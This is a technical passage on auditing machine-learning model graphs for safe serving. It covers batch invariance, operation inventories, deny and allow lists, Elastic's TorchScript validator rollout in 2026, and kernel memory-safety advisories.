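A graph that passes can still give slightly different answers in different batches, because GPU kernels often change the order of their sums to suit the size of the batch, and the order affects rounding. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, for example, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 1 if the computer subtracts first but 0 if it adds first, because the format rounds 100,000,001 to 100,000,000.

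These differences sometimes reach the client. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) compared prompts run alone with the same prompts run in batches of 50, and the model's preferred next token changed for 1.0% of the prompts. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) changed only the load on SGLang, another program for serving language models, and its answers changed on 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems.

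A kernel is *batch-invariant* if it produces exactly the same bits for a request whatever else is in the batch. Ordinary correctness tests usually accept small rounding errors, so they do not establish batch invariance. *God Does Not Play Dice* (Bao, Wang and Chen, 2026) examined published GPU kernels written by AI agents. Of the 83 that could process batches, 19 were not batch-invariant.

Rounding differences reveal less than a shared scale does, because they mostly reflect how much work is in the batch, not what the other clients sent. They are acceptable for many services. An operator who needs identical answers needs both a proof about the graph and batch-invariant kernels. Xin and colleagues' system chooses kernels consistently, but it assumes that each output is mathematically a function of its own input, which the Batch Isolation Checker tries to prove.

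vLLM has an optional batch-invariant mode, but according to vLLM's *Batch Invariance*, it is still in beta and may reduce performance. Xin and colleagues found that the equivalent modes in vLLM and SGLang took between 1.67 and 10.3 times as long per output token as the standard settings. Their own system took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long.

*CoRun* (2026) describes a weaker property, position invariance, which requires a request's output to stay the same when the request moves to another place in a batch of the same shape. If the server pads every batch to the same shape, position-invariant kernels are enough to keep other clients from changing a request's output.

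### Timing and saved conversations

Küchler and colleagues leave timing out of their analysis, so a graph that passes may still leak information through its response times. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) reports that a language model request with 10,000 tokens of context took 38.3% longer per output token when one request with 128,000 tokens joined its batch, and 79.7% longer when two did. A client who measures response times may be able to tell when another client in the batch is processing a long document, but not what the document contains. Putting clients in separate batches removes this source of delay, although clients that share a processor can still slow each other down.

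The check also relies on the server to put each request in the right place in the batch and return each output to the right client. This matters most for conversations, because a server may save intermediate results and feed them back into the graph when the client sends another message. If the server supplies the wrong client's saved data, the graph will process it correctly and return an answer based on someone else's conversation.

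*The Illusion of Local Privacy* (2026) reports a failure of this kind. In all 200 trials, a server restored one client's saved conversation for another client before the model generated anything. The model then repeated secret information from the conversation in 126 trials. The server had checked the clients' identities correctly, but not whether the saved conversation belonged to the client requesting it. No change to the graph could have fixed this, so the operator has to test the server's handling of saved data separately.

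## Listing every operation a request can reach

The auditor needs an *inventory*, a list of every operation that a request can run or that TensorFlow runs while loading the model. With an incomplete list, the auditor could miss a ReadFile node and fail to trace its file name, or leave an array out of the memory total.

The names at the top level of the graph file are not a complete list of the model's operations. In a model exported from a current version of TensorFlow, the top level usually contains little except inputs, variables, tables and a few StatefulPartitionedCall nodes. Each of these nodes runs a function stored elsewhere in the same file, and that function may contain the entire model. For example, deep-diver (2022) posted a listing of an image model whose output comes from a node named StatefulPartitionedCall, a name that doesn't describe what the model does.

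### The procedure

1. Copy the model's directory, record a hash of every file, and parse the graph file as data without loading the model.
2. List every variant of the graph and every signature in each variant.
3. For each signature, put the nodes that produce its outputs on a to-do list.
4. Take a node off the list. Record its operation, its name and the function that contains it. Add every node that sends it data and every node that must finish before it starts.
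5. If the node refers to functions, add all of their nodes. These include called functions, both sides of a branch, and the condition and body of a loop. If the node uses a graph stored as data, parse that graph and add its nodes too.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 until the list is empty, skipping nodes already recorded.
7. Do the same for everything that runs at load time, and keep those nodes in a separate part of the inventory.
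8. Compare the operation names with the standard operations in the server's version of TensorFlow. For each name that is not standard, find the library that supplies it.
9. Record each node's attributes and constant inputs, such as paths, addresses and size limits.

The procedure always ends because the file has a finite number of nodes and the auditor records each one once. The auditor records a loop's body only once, no matter how many times the loop runs.

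### What each step catches

Parsing is safer than loading because it runs none of the model's operations, and it takes very little code. Hugging Face's *check_tf_ops.py*, which checks whether a model can be converted to ONNX, opens saved_model.pb and collects the operation names from every variant and stored function. TensorFlow can split a graph file that would exceed 2 GB, in which case a parser has to merge the pieces first.

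A script like this is a good start, but it does not show which operations a request can reach. SaveV2 and RestoreV2, for example, would appear on the list for almost every model. Tracing the graph back from its outputs separates these operations from the ones that clients can run.

The auditor has to check every variant because the server may not load the first one in the file. TensorFlow's *meta graph.proto*, which defines the format, explains that loaders use tags to pick a variant for a particular purpose or type of hardware. A model might have one variant tagged "serve" and another tagged "serve, gpu", with different operations in each.

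The same definition has a field for a list of the graph's operations. The program that wrote the file also wrote this list, so an auditor should compile a new one.

*Control dependencies* are edges that carry no data and only make one node wait for another. In the graph file, they start with "^". They matter most for operations with side effects. A logging operation, for example, returns nothing, so a walk that followed only data edges back from the model's output would miss it. TensorFlow's code for walking the graph backwards, in a copy published by NetApp (2021), lets the caller skip control dependencies.

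Recording every node in a function is safer than walking back from its outputs, because TensorFlow can run a function's side effects even if no output depends on them. A function may also have several callers. For example, a function might read a file whose path it takes as an argument, with one caller passing a constant path and another passing a client's text. The inventory needs only one entry for the ReadFile node, but the auditor has to trace the path argument through both calls.

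Even security tools have missed operations inside stored functions. Daketey (2026), in *fix*, a proposed change to the open-source scanner ModelAudit, reported that the scanner checked only top-level nodes for dangerous operations, although in malicious models these are often inside functions. An automated review by CodeRabbit warned that the new code reused a variable name, which would have made two existing checks examine the wrong nodes. Daketey withdrew the change the same day because one of ModelAudit's developers had proposed another.

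A few operations hold or receive an entire program as data. DatasetFromGraph builds a dataset from a graph that arrives as a string, and XlaCallModule runs a compiled program stored in one of its attributes. The auditor can parse a program that is fixed in the model and add its operations to the inventory. If a client supplies the program, the auditor can't list its operations in advance, and the model has to fail the audit.

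Load-time steps have their own entry point. The SavedModel guide's listing of MobileNet shows an entry called \_\_saved_model_init_op next to the ordinary signature. In deep-diver's listing, this entry leads to a node called NoOp, which does nothing. But in a model with a vocabulary table, NoOp has control dependencies on the steps that fill the table, so an auditor who stopped at NoOp would miss them. It is also worth testing that the server refuses a request that names this entry.

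Some code in the directory is not in the graph. JFrog explains that the file keras_metadata.pb can hold compiled Python code for Lambda layers, which let developers add their own Python steps to a Keras model. ModelServer does not run Python, but an auditor who opens the model in Keras might run that code by accident. JFrog gives instructions for extracting the code without loading the model.

Custom operations need a separate search because, as in LiteRT, their code is outside the model file. Google's *Supported Select TensorFlow operators* shows an example of loading such code from a compiled library with `tf.load_op_library`. Even packages that Google maintains, such as TensorFlow Text, need their own import. Protect AI's *PAIT TF 300* flags any SavedModel that contains an unknown operation. For each custom operation, the inventory should include the library's version and a hash of its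 file on the server.

### What saved_model_cli reports

TensorFlow's command-line tool for inspecting models, saved_model_cli, has a show command that prints a model's variants, its signatures, and the type, shape and name of each input and output. This covers the second step of the procedure, but the command does not list operations.

In a TensorFlow 1 copy of *saved_model_cli.py* (2017), the scan command compares a graph's operations with a deny list that contains only ReadFile, WriteFile and PrintV2. It prints any matches, or a message that there are none. A graph that lists files with MatchingFiles or stops the server with Abort would pass the scan.

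Scan covers some functions but probably not the ones that matter most. It gets its list of operations from a routine in TensorFlow's *meta_graph.py* (2015). That routine enters a function if a node's operation has the function's name, then follows any further calls made the same way. StatefulPartitionedCall, branches and loops name their functions in attributes, which the routine does not read. Judging from the code, this version of scan could report no matches for a model whose main function writes a file. TensorFlow uses the same routine to compile the list of operations it stores in the model file, so that list could have the same gap.

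TensorFlow's developers may have closed this gap in later versions. An auditor can check the installed version by exporting three tiny models that each print a message: one from a called function, one from a branch and one from a loop body. If scan misses PrintV2 in even one of them, it could also miss operations in a real model, so a clean result is weak evidence. The same models can test other scanners, including the auditor's own script.

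In the TensorFlow 1 copy of TensorFlow's tool, the show command's --all option prints only the model's variants and signatures. A newer version, kept in Android's source repository, also lists the model's functions, and it loads the model to do so. Running show --all may therefore load an untrusted program, even though the command appears only to read a file.

The tool loads the model into a new, empty graph, which probably keeps most operations from running. But the loader still processes the whole model, and it fails if the model needs a custom operation missing from the auditor's copy of TensorFlow. For a model from an outside supplier, the auditor should use --all only in a sandbox, or parse the file with a script instead. The tool's run command also needs a sandbox because it executes the model.

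### The same inventory for TorchScript and ONNX

In TorchScript, a call to another function or method appears as a single node. PyTorch can *inline* these calls, replacing each one with the body of the function it calls. The auditor then has one graph for each method the server offers and does not have to look up functions by name.

Inlining leaves branches and loops in place. A branch node contains two blocks of nodes, one for each side, and a loop node contains one block for its body. Blocks can contain more branches and loops, so the script has to visit every block inside every node. A few nodes, such as those that start a task in parallel, may keep their body in an attribute instead of a block.

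PyTorch has to load a model before it can inline the calls, and loading a TorchScript file can run code from it. The auditor should therefore load the file in a sandbox. A TorchScript file is a ZIP archive that contains the model's code as text, so the auditor can read the code before loading the file.

A list of the main graph's nodes is incomplete in ONNX, as it is in TensorFlow, because branch and loop nodes keep their bodies in attributes and a file can define its own functions.

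### A text classifier from inventory to re-export

Suppose a company wants to offer a small model that scores customers' messages by urgency. The model splits each message into words, and a vocabulary table turns the words into numbers. An *embedding*, a table of parameters, then gives 64 values for each word. The model averages these over the message and multiplies the average by one of two columns of weights to get a score. A branch chooses the column by message length, because the developer found that long messages needed different weights.

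The company wrote the model itself and plans to turn on batching, with at most 32 messages in a batch. The file has one variant and one ordinary signature, whose only input is a list of messages. At the top level, the auditor finds nothing alarming: an input, some constants, variables, a table, a NoOp and several StatefulPartitionedCall nodes. Following the functions gives a fuller picture:

```
Runs on every request
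  StatefulPartitionedCall
    signature_wrapper
      StatefulPartitionedCall
        classify
          StringSplitV2, LookupTableFindV2, SparseToDense
          ResourceGather, arithmetic for the average
          If
            short_messages: matrix product
            long_messages:  matrix product, StringFormat, PrintV2

Runs at load time
  InitializeTableFromTextFileV2, RestoreV2

In the file, but not reachable from the signature
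  SaveV2
```

PrintV2 is a leftover from development. To find it, the auditor had to follow two function calls, enter the branch for long messages and then follow a control dependency. The completed inventory has three items that need changes:

| Item | What the auditor recorded | Verdict | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| StatefulPartitionedCall | Each call names one function in the file | Accept | None |
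| StringSplitV2, SparseToDense | No limit on words; the array is as wide as the longest message | Reject | Limit the number of words |
| Vocabulary table, LookupTableFindV2 | Unknown words become 0; no request can change the table | Accept | None |
| Embedding, ResourceGather | Row numbers come from the vocabulary table | Accept | None, if the embedding has a row for every number in the vocabulary |
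| Arithmetic and matrix products | Each result uses one message | Accept | None |
| If | The condition is the width of the whole array | Reject with batching | Choose the weights for each message separately |
| StringFormat, PrintV2 | Prints the messages to the server's log | Reject | Delete |
| InitializeTableFromTextFileV2 | Load time only; constant path to a file in the assets directory | Accept | Record the file's hash |
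| RestoreV2 | Load time only; reads the model's own checkpoint | Accept | Record the checkpoint's hash |
| SaveV2 | No request can run it | Accept | Deny the server write access to the model's directory |
| Custom operations | None | Accept | None |

The developer added the logging line to see how often long messages arrived. Since the line is in only one branch, tests with short messages would never have revealed it. The default limit of six printed items gives little protection because each item is a whole message, so a single batch could put six customers' complete messages in the log.

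The memory problem comes from padding. SparseToDense puts the word numbers in a rectangular array, with one row per message, and fills the unused places with 0. One message of a million one-letter words takes up about 2 MB. In a batch with 31 short messages, it makes every row a million entries wide, and looking up the embedding then needs:

32 messages × 1,000,000 words × 64 values × 4 bytes = 8,192,000,000 bytes, or about 8.2 GB

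The branch also depends on the width of this array. When the developer tested one message at a time, the width was the length of that message, so the branch worked. In a batch, the width is the length of the longest message, so one client's long message changes the weights for everyone.

To see the effect, take the message "broken thanks" and only two of the 64 values. If "broken" has the values (4, 0) and "thanks" has (0, 2), their average is (2, 1):

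| Batch | Weights | Score |
|---|---|---|
| "broken thanks" alone | Short: (1, −1) | 2 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 1 |
| "broken thanks" with another client's 60-word message | Long: (1, 1) | 2 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 3 |

If the company treats scores above 2 as urgent, a stranger's message has made this one urgent.

The developer fixes all three problems in the source code and exports the model again. Deleting the logging line removes StringFormat and PrintV2. To limit memory use, the developer sets StringSplitV2's maxsplit attribute, which caps the number of splits, to 200. The old graph had the default of −1, which means no limit. The rest of a longer message now stays together as one final entry, so no row has more than 201 entries. The embedding values for a full batch then take at most about 1.6 MB.

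To replace the branch, the new graph calculates both scores for every message and uses an operation called SelectV2 to pick one according to that message's own length. This costs one extra matrix product, which is cheap in such a small model. Leaving aside the function calls, the re-exported graph is:

| Node | Operation | Takes its input from | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| messages | Placeholder | the client | at most 32, enforced by the server |
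| words | StringSplitV2 | messages | at most 200 splits |
| word numbers | LookupTableFindV2 | words and the vocabulary table | 0 for unknown words |
| padded array | SparseToDense | word numbers | fills unused places with 0 |
| word values | ResourceGather | padded array and the embedding | none |
| averages | Arithmetic | word values | leaves out row 0 of the embedding |
| lengths | Arithmetic | words | one count per message |
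| short scores | Matrix product | averages and the short weights | none |
| long scores | Matrix product | averages and the long weights | none |
| scores | SelectV2 | lengths, short scores and long scores | long scores above 50 words |

The auditor then repeats the whole inventory, because exporting creates a new file and a change in the source code can change the graph unexpectedly. The `If`, `StringFormat` and `PrintV2` operations should be gone, and the only additions should be `SelectV2` and the arithmetic for the lengths. "Broken thanks" should now score 1 both alone and next to a 60-word message. Messages of more than 200 words may get different scores than before, so the developer also has to check that the model is still accurate enough on them.

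## Deny lists, allow lists and the Elasticsearch case

The auditor of the text classifier judged each item in the inventory separately. An operator who runs hundreds of models, or who lets users upload their own, needs a program to do part of this work. The simplest kind compares the operation names in the inventory with a fixed list. A program with a *deny list* rejects any graph that uses a listed operation, while one with an *allow list* rejects any graph that uses an unlisted operation.

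A deny list and an allow list give the same result for every operation the list's author has considered. If a graph contains an operation the author never considered, a deny list accepts it and an allow list rejects it.

### A deny list with three entries

The scan command in saved_model_cli uses a deny list. The list started with two operations, ReadFile and WriteFile, and TensorFlow's developers later added PrintV2.

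TensorFlow's main operations for reaching files, other machines or Python code outside the graph have at least 16 names, and the deny list includes only these three. Of the seven functions in Nabeel and Starov's published list, scan checks for only PrintV2. The deny list is even shorter compared with the 1,083 functions that Zhu and colleagues sorted by capability, though not all of those are separate operations.

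Scanners that match a few names have missed harmful models.

A longer list would help, but almost every SavedModel contains SaveV2 and RestoreV2. To list those two, the program would have to check only the operations that a request can reach.

A deny list is still an easy way to catch honest mistakes. It would have found the forgotten PrintV2 node in the text classifier if the program looked inside stored functions.

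### The case for allow lists, and their costs

The table compares how the two kinds of list handle an operation:

| Operation in the graph | Deny list | Allow list |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, and someone has reviewed it | Rejects | Rejects |
| Harmless, and someone has reviewed it | Accepts | Accepts |
| Harmful, and nobody has reviewed it | Accepts | Rejects |
| Harmless, and nobody has reviewed it | Accepts | Rejects |

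Both lists will have gaps, because frameworks have thousands of operations and few people know them all. People soon notice a gap in an allow list, because a legitimate model fails to load and its owner complains, but they may not notice a gap in a deny list until someone exploits it.

An allow list produces false alarms because it rejects every harmless model that uses unusual arithmetic. If this happens often, users will press for exceptions, and whoever maintains the list may start adding operations without examining them closely.

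Both kinds of list also need to be reviewed at each framework release, because TensorFlow's developers often give a changed operation a new name, such as DebugIdentityV2. An out-of-date allow list rejects the new name, which causes outages for models that use it. An out-of-date deny list accepts it, which leaves a security hole if the operation is unsafe.

Neither deny lists nor allow lists check how a graph uses an operation. A sensible allow list for text models would include StringSplitV2 and If, which many good models need. If the logging line were removed from the first version of the text classifier, this list would accept the classifier despite its memory and batching faults.

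### How Elastic built its list

Elasticsearch, Elastic's search engine, lets users with the right privileges upload TorchScript models, which makes them model suppliers, some of whom may be malicious. It runs the models in a separate process called pytorch_inference, which already had a sandbox. edsavage (2026), in *[ML] Harden pytorch_inference with TorchScript model graph validation*, a pull request (a proposed code change) merged into Elastic's code on 12 March, added a validator that checks each model's operations before the process runs it.

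The validator inlines the model's calls and visits every nested block. It then applies two lists. The deny list has four operations:

- from_file, which can read files.
- execute_with_args, whose name suggests that it runs other code with arguments the model supplies.
- CallFunction and CallMethod, which call code stored elsewhere in the model. Inlining should have replaced both, so if one remains, there is part of the program that the validator has not seen.

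The allow list had 82 operations, about 4% of the more than 2,000 built into TorchScript's engine. Zhou and Song had drawn attention to one of the others, the file-writing operation save, in 2025. It is not one of the four forbidden operations, so a validator with only the deny list would have accepted it. But no reference model needed it, so it was not on the allow list, and the validator rejected it as unrecognized.

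Although an allow list already excludes every forbidden operation, edsavage gave several reasons for keeping a deny list too. With a deny list, the validator can give a clearer error message when it finds an operation known to be dangerous. The deny list also protects against mistakes in the allow list. If a developer accidentally added from_file to the permitted operations, the validator would still reject it.

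edsavage did not choose the permitted operations by going through all 2,000. A script collected them from existing models:

1. Load a reference model from Hugging Face.
2. Convert it to TorchScript, normally by running it once on sample input and recording the operations.
3. Inline the calls and list every operation in the result.
4. Do the same for the other reference models and combine the lists.

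Ten common model designs used 71 different operations in total. Adding ten models published by Elastic did not change the total, because they used the same designs. Two models would not convert with the current software, so edsavage dropped them from the reference set. They were BART and Elastic's copy of multilingual-e5-small, whose omission mattered later.

Three tiny models from Elasticsearch's own tests then turned out to need operations outside the list, such as loops, random numbers and arrays filled with ones. edsavage added these, reasoning that they were safe and could not read or write anything. The list had grown to 82 operations by the time of the merge.

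The validator also rejects any graph with more than a million nodes after inlining, to stop a huge graph from exhausting the validator itself. Ordinary transformers have on the order of 10,000 nodes, about a hundredth of the cap. The cap does not limit the resources a model uses when it runs.

### What the first tests could show

Before the merge, edsavage tested the validator on 27 legitimate models, 24 from Hugging Face and three from Elasticsearch's tests. It accepted all of them and rejected all six malicious models that edsavage had made to test it.

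The 27 acceptances are weak evidence of a low false alarm rate, because most of these models were almost certain to pass. The 24 Hugging Face models included the reference models used to build the list, and edsavage had already added the operations that the three test models needed. A fair estimate of the rate requires models that were not used to build the list, preferably the exact files that customers run.

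The malicious models tested how the validator searches a model more than they tested its list. Three contained from_file, and three contained operations outside the allow list. In some of them, the operation was several levels down in a submodule or on one side of a branch, so their rejection showed that the validator checks those places.

One of the six models used sines, cosines, tangents and exponentials. None of these functions can harm a server, and many scientific models need them. The validator rejected the model because the reference models did not use these functions. An allow list should work this way, but the same rule would reject a benign model that used them.

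### Twelve days in March

The first false alarm came almost immediately and involved ELSER v2, Elastic's own model for searching text by meaning. Users who import it with Eland, Elastic's Python tool, can get a quantized version that uses two operations missing from the list, an in-place multiplication and quantized::linear_dynamic. Elastic's developers added both to the list by 13 March. On the same day, a second developer, valeriy42, withdrew the addition and the whole validator.

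edsavage (2026) prepared a new version in another pull request with the same title. This time edsavage ran Elasticsearch's full inference and machine learning test suites, 974 tests, with the validator switched on. The tests showed that the allow list lacked six operations used by Elasticsearch's default model for reordering search results. Two popular Hugging Face models needed five more, including one that sums the elements of an array and one that checks whether two values are equal. edsavage found another two by examining the files of deployed models.

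The new version was merged on 19 March, and edsavage reverted it the next day. The final version followed on 24 March and added one operation, norm, which calculates the length of a vector. According to edsavage, its absence had "caused production failures" because the copy of multilingual-e5-small bundled with Elasticsearch uses it.

| Date in 2026 | Change | Operations added |
|---|---|---|
| 12 March | First version merged | 82 to start with |
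| By 13 March | Fix for quantized models | 2 |
| 13 March | Fix and validator withdrawn | none |
| 19 March | Second version merged | 13 |
| 20 March | Second version withdrawn | none |
| 24 March | Final version merged | 1 |

The list therefore grew by at least 16 operations, or about a fifth, in 12 days, all of them from models that customers could already use.

The norm case is the most instructive because more careful use of the original method would not have found it. Current versions of PyTorch replace norm with a newer operation when they convert a model, so a newly converted copy of multilingual-e5-small does not contain it, but the older file included with Elasticsearch does. edsavage's checks had included a newly converted copy, which passed. To write a regression test, edsavage had to convert a small model with a similar structure and restore norm by hand.

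An operator who builds an allow list should extract the operations from the model files in service, because converting the same models again can give different graphs. Operations from old files have to stay on the list as long as anyone uses those files, even if no current tool can produce those operations.

edsavage made two changes to catch such problems sooner. One was a file that records the operations of each reference model, together with a test that fails if the allow list no longer covers them. This should help when Elastic moves to a new version of PyTorch. The other was a separate set of automated tests that run Elasticsearch's default models with the validator on.

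An operator can also avoid most of the outages by introducing a list in stages. At first, the validator only records which models it would have rejected and lets them run. Once the record has stayed empty for a few weeks of normal use, the operator can turn on rejection. Elastic's validator rejected models from the start, so its developers learned which operations were missing from its list when models stopped working.

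### A switch to turn the validator off

Withdrawing the validator removed it for everyone, including users whose models had passed. On 26 March, edsavage (2026), in *[ML] Add bypass for graph validation*, proposed letting operators turn off the check without waiting for new software. The first version used an environment variable, a setting that a program reads from the operating system when it starts. valeriy42 objected that this was impractical and asked for a setting in Elasticsearch itself. Customers of a hosted service usually cannot change environment variables on its machines. edsavage replaced the variable with a command-line option that Elasticsearch could pass to pytorch_inference.

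The proposal included a script that ran the validator on malicious models. GitHub's automated reviewer found that if the script failed to generate a model, perhaps because of a different PyTorch version, it skipped that model and could still report success, even if the validator never ran. It is safer for the script to fail when it cannot create one of its test models.

Elastic adopted the switch and documents it as `xpack.ml.trained_models.graph_validation_enabled`, available since version 9.4. Validation is on by default, and operators can change the setting while the system is running. Elastic describes turning validation off as an "operational escape hatch" for cases such as a supported model that fails unexpectedly, and warns that this reduces assurance about what a model does.

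An attacker who can change such a switch can disable the check. Elastic reduces this risk with its operator privileges feature, which, when enabled, lets only operators change the setting. But without a switch, one false alarm could take a customer's search service offline until the next release, and the customer might respond by staying on an older version that has no validator.

An operator who turns off the documented setting to load one rejected model also removes the check from every other model that starts while it is off. An exception for one operation in one model, identified by the file's hash, would remove much less protection. An operator who builds a similar validator could offer such exceptions first and keep the general switch for emergencies.

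### What Elastic released

The validator first appears in Elastic's release notes under version 9.4.0. The same version added operations for EuroBERT, a family of multilingual language models, and for Jina v5, a model that turns text into numbers for searching. It also made Jina v5 the default model for Elasticsearch's semantic text fields. Later versions made the checks stricter, as Elastic's notes up to 9.5.2 record:

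| Version | Change |
|---|---|
| 9.4.0 | The validator, with operations for EuroBERT and Jina v5 |
| 9.4.5 and 9.5.1 | A check for a model's custom loading code, and a fifth forbidden operation |
| 9.5.2 | Rejection of a model if the check for loading code cannot finish |

A TorchScript model can include its own code for restoring its saved state, and PyTorch runs this code while it loads the file. The original validator examined the graph after loading, which was too late to stop such code. Elasticsearch now checks for this code before loading a model and rejects any model that contains it. Elasticsearch added the fifth forbidden operation, inductor::_reinterpret_tensor, in the same versions that fixed a memory flaw Elastic (2026) described in advisory ESA-2026-123.

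Any validator should reject a model if it can't read part of the file, because the unread part could contain anything. The change in 9.5.2 follows this rule. Elastic's official notes show that the change had also reached the older 9.4 series by version 9.4.8, and they still listed the validator in November 2026.

It is less clear whether the earlier series have the validator. In March, Elastic's developers planned to add it to every supported version, and edsavage merged copies for 8.19, 9.2 and 9.3. But the release notes for 9.2.7, 9.2.8 and 9.3.2 to 9.3.4 do not mention it, so Elastic probably withdrew those copies before release. Elastic's settings page for 8.19 does not list the switch either, although that series could have the validator without it. Operators of these versions should not assume that Elasticsearch checks their models' operations.

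Despite the validator, Elastic's *Compatible third party models* warns that PyTorch models can execute code on the server and tells users to accept them only from trusted sources.

### Familiar operations and harmless ones

Elastic's list contains the operations that appeared in models its developers knew. An operation's presence on such a list shows that it is familiar, but someone also has to examine what it can do to determine whether it is harmless.

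For most of the list, the difference has little practical effect, because transformers consist largely of ordinary arithmetic. It also makes sense for Elastic to start with what its customers use, since a list that rejected their models would be useless. But some of the additions show what this method can miss.

Elasticsearch's allow list includes loops and the operation that fills an array with ones because a toy model in its tests needed them. edsavage asked whether these operations could open a file, and neither can. But both can exhaust a server's resources unless something limits the number of loop iterations and the requested array shape.

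Elastic's allow list includes quantized::linear_dynamic because ELSER v2 uses it. In PyTorch, this operation computes one scale for its whole input array, so it can leak data within a batch, as ONNX's DynamicQuantizeLinear can. Elastic designed its validator to guard against malicious uploads rather than leaks between clients, so a model that passes it isn't necessarily safe to batch.

The remedy is to use observed models to decide which operations to review first, and then to record a verdict on each one. A bare list of names has room only for yes or no, while many operations are safe under some conditions and unsafe under others:

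| Verdict | Example | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | Addition | None, once the auditor has bounded the size of its inputs |
| Allow with a limit | Tile | The graph limits the repeat count |
| Allow with a fixed setting | ReadFile | The path is a constant that the auditor has approved |
| Allow without batching | DynamicQuantizeLinear | Each array holds one client's data |
| Reject | Abort | No condition makes it acceptable |

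A program can check some of these conditions, such as whether a path is a constant. For the others, it can pass the node to a person along with the reason. This takes more work than collecting names, but at ten minutes per operation, a list of 82 would take only about 14 hours.

An operator who serves only a few models can use a much shorter list. After auditing a graph, the operator saves its inventory and uses it as the allow list for later exports of the same model. The list for the re-exported text classifier would contain only that model's operations. If a developer later added another print statement for debugging, the program would reject the next export because it would contain PrintV2.

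The saved inventory should include attributes and constants as well as names. Suppose the developer removed the limit of 200 splits by mistake. The new graph would contain the same operations as before, and only StringSplitV2's maxsplit attribute would have changed, from 200 to −1. Comparing names alone would not reveal this change.

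## Faulty operations and confinement of the server

An audit depends on every kernel following its operation's specification. If a kernel is faulty, a graph can pass every check on its operations, attributes and array sizes and still give an attacker control of the server process. Server operators therefore also confine the process to limit what such an attacker can reach.

### An address calculated from a number in the model

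In August 2026 Elastic disclosed a fault of this kind in the process that runs uploaded models in Elasticsearch. One operation calculated a memory address from an offset stored in the model, without checking that the address was inside the array's memory. In advisory ESA-2026-123, Elastic warned that a crafted model could read and write other memory this way. That would crash the process, and an attacker with enough control over its memory layout might be able to run arbitrary code in it. The flaw's entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, *CVE-2026-72642 Detail* (2026), gives 13 August as the publication date.

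Offsets are a normal part of how frameworks store arrays. To avoid copying data, several arrays can share one block of memory. If a graph selects the last rows of a matrix, for example, the new array can use the same block but start at a later position. The framework describes such an array by its starting position s, its sizes n₁, n₂ and so on, and its strides t₁, t₂ and so on. A stride is the number of positions between neighboring elements along one dimension. For a block of N values, an array with at least one element and no negative strides fits if

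s ≥ 0 and s + (n₁ − 1)t₁ + (n₂ − 1)t₂ + … < N

In a block of ten numbers at positions 0 to 9, a row of four that starts at position 3 fits because it ends at position 6. A row of four that starts at position 8 would end at position 11, outside the block. A kernel that doesn't check for this reads or overwrites whatever else is stored at positions 10 and 11.

An auditor who judged operations by their capabilities would have considered this one harmless and grouped it with Reshape, because it opens no files, makes no network connections and needs hardly any memory.

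### Whether the operation was on the allow list

The unnamed operation in Elastic's advisory is almost certainly inductor::_reinterpret_tensor, which Elastic forbade in the versions that fixed the flaw. A comment in PyTorch's *inductor_ops.h* describes it as similar to as_strided, which sets an array's starting position and strides directly, except that _reinterpret_tensor adds its offset to the existing one.

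Before those versions, the validator did not explicitly forbid the operation, but it may still have rejected it, because it also rejects any operation that is not on its allow list. However, Elastic counts versions 9.4.0 to 9.4.4 as vulnerable, even though they validate models by default.

The more likely explanation is that a model could run the operation from its custom loading code, before the validator examined the graph. Elastic forbade the operation and started rejecting models with such code in the same change. It is less likely that the operation was on the allow list, because Elastic built that list from ordinary transformers, which probably did not contain an operation that belongs to PyTorch's compiler.

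Elastic's developers already knew that offsets could be dangerous. The new test files for edsavage's second version of the validator, prepared in March, included a malicious model built on as_strided that the validator had to reject. The allow list blocked as_strided by omitting it, and would have blocked the newer operation the same way if the check had come early enough.

### Two related advisories

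Elastic published two other advisories in 2026 about models that could run code on the server:

| Advisory | What a crafted model could do | Access an attacker needed | Fixed in | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESA-2026-18 | Run code through a known flaw in PyTorch (CVE-2025-32434) | The machine_learning_admin role | 8.19.8, 9.1.8 | 7.2 |
| ESA-2026-114 (CVE-2026-72649) | Run code with access to more system calls than intended | Permission to create, upload and deploy models | 8.19.20, 9.4.5, 9.5.1 | 8.8 |
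| ESA-2026-123 (CVE-2026-72642) | Corrupt memory, and possibly run code | Permission to upload and deploy models | 8.19.20, 9.4.5, 9.5.1 | 8.8 |

The first flaw was more severe than its score suggests. Elastic (2026) rated the required privileges as high in ESA-2026-18 but low in ESA-2026-114. The ratings are otherwise identical, so this judgment accounts for the whole difference in score. But according to Elastic's *Create trained models API*, creating a model requires the manage_ml privilege, which the machine_learning_admin role includes. The three attacks therefore needed roughly the same access.

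An ordinary client who could only send text to a deployed model could not use any of them. An operator who cannot upgrade can reduce the danger by restricting who may upload models, or remove it by turning off machine learning. Turning it off also disables features that don't use uploaded models, such as anomaly detection.

### Bugs that a client can trigger

The offset in ESA-2026-123 was part of the model, so only the model's supplier could set it. An operator who served only their own models would have been safe from that attack without a patch. Other kernel bugs depend on values in a request, so a client can trigger them even if the model's developer acted in good faith.

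ONNX Runtime is a widely used program that runs ONNX models. A proposed code change to it, *Fix out-of-bounds read vulnerability in ArrayFeatureExtractor* (2026), describes a bug in an operation that picks elements from an array by position. The positions are an input, and a negative one could make the operation return data from elsewhere in the process's memory. Suppose a model lets clients choose which of 20 measurements to use. An auditor who trusted the specification would expect a bad position to cause an error, but because of the bug, the reply could contain fragments of other clients' requests.

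To sort kernel bugs in this way, the auditor can use the method for file paths and follow the dangerous value back to its source:

| Source of the value | Who can trigger the bug | What the operator can do besides patching |
|---|---|---|
| A constant or attribute in the graph | The supplier of the graph | Accept graphs only from trusted suppliers |
| A parameter | The supplier of the checkpoint | Approve each checkpoint |
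| A number in the request | Any client | Limit the number's range inside the graph |
| A file in the request | Any client | Accept few formats, and decode the rest in a sandbox |

Limiting the range is worthwhile even when the specification says that the operation checks it. In the example with 20 measurements, the graph can replace any position below 0 with 0 and any above 19 with 19. The faulty kernel then never receives an out-of-range position that would trigger the bug. This adds only two small operations, and it also protects against undiscovered bugs of this type. It does not help if a position within the range triggers the bug.

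### Which memory bugs count in TensorFlow

In their security policy, TensorFlow's developers similarly recognize memory corruption in an operation as a security issue only if it is "reachable and exploitable through production-grade, benign models". A bug like the one in ESA-2026-123 would not qualify, because it needs a hostile graph. Elastic had to treat it as a security issue because Elasticsearch lets authorized users upload models and is supposed to contain what those models do.

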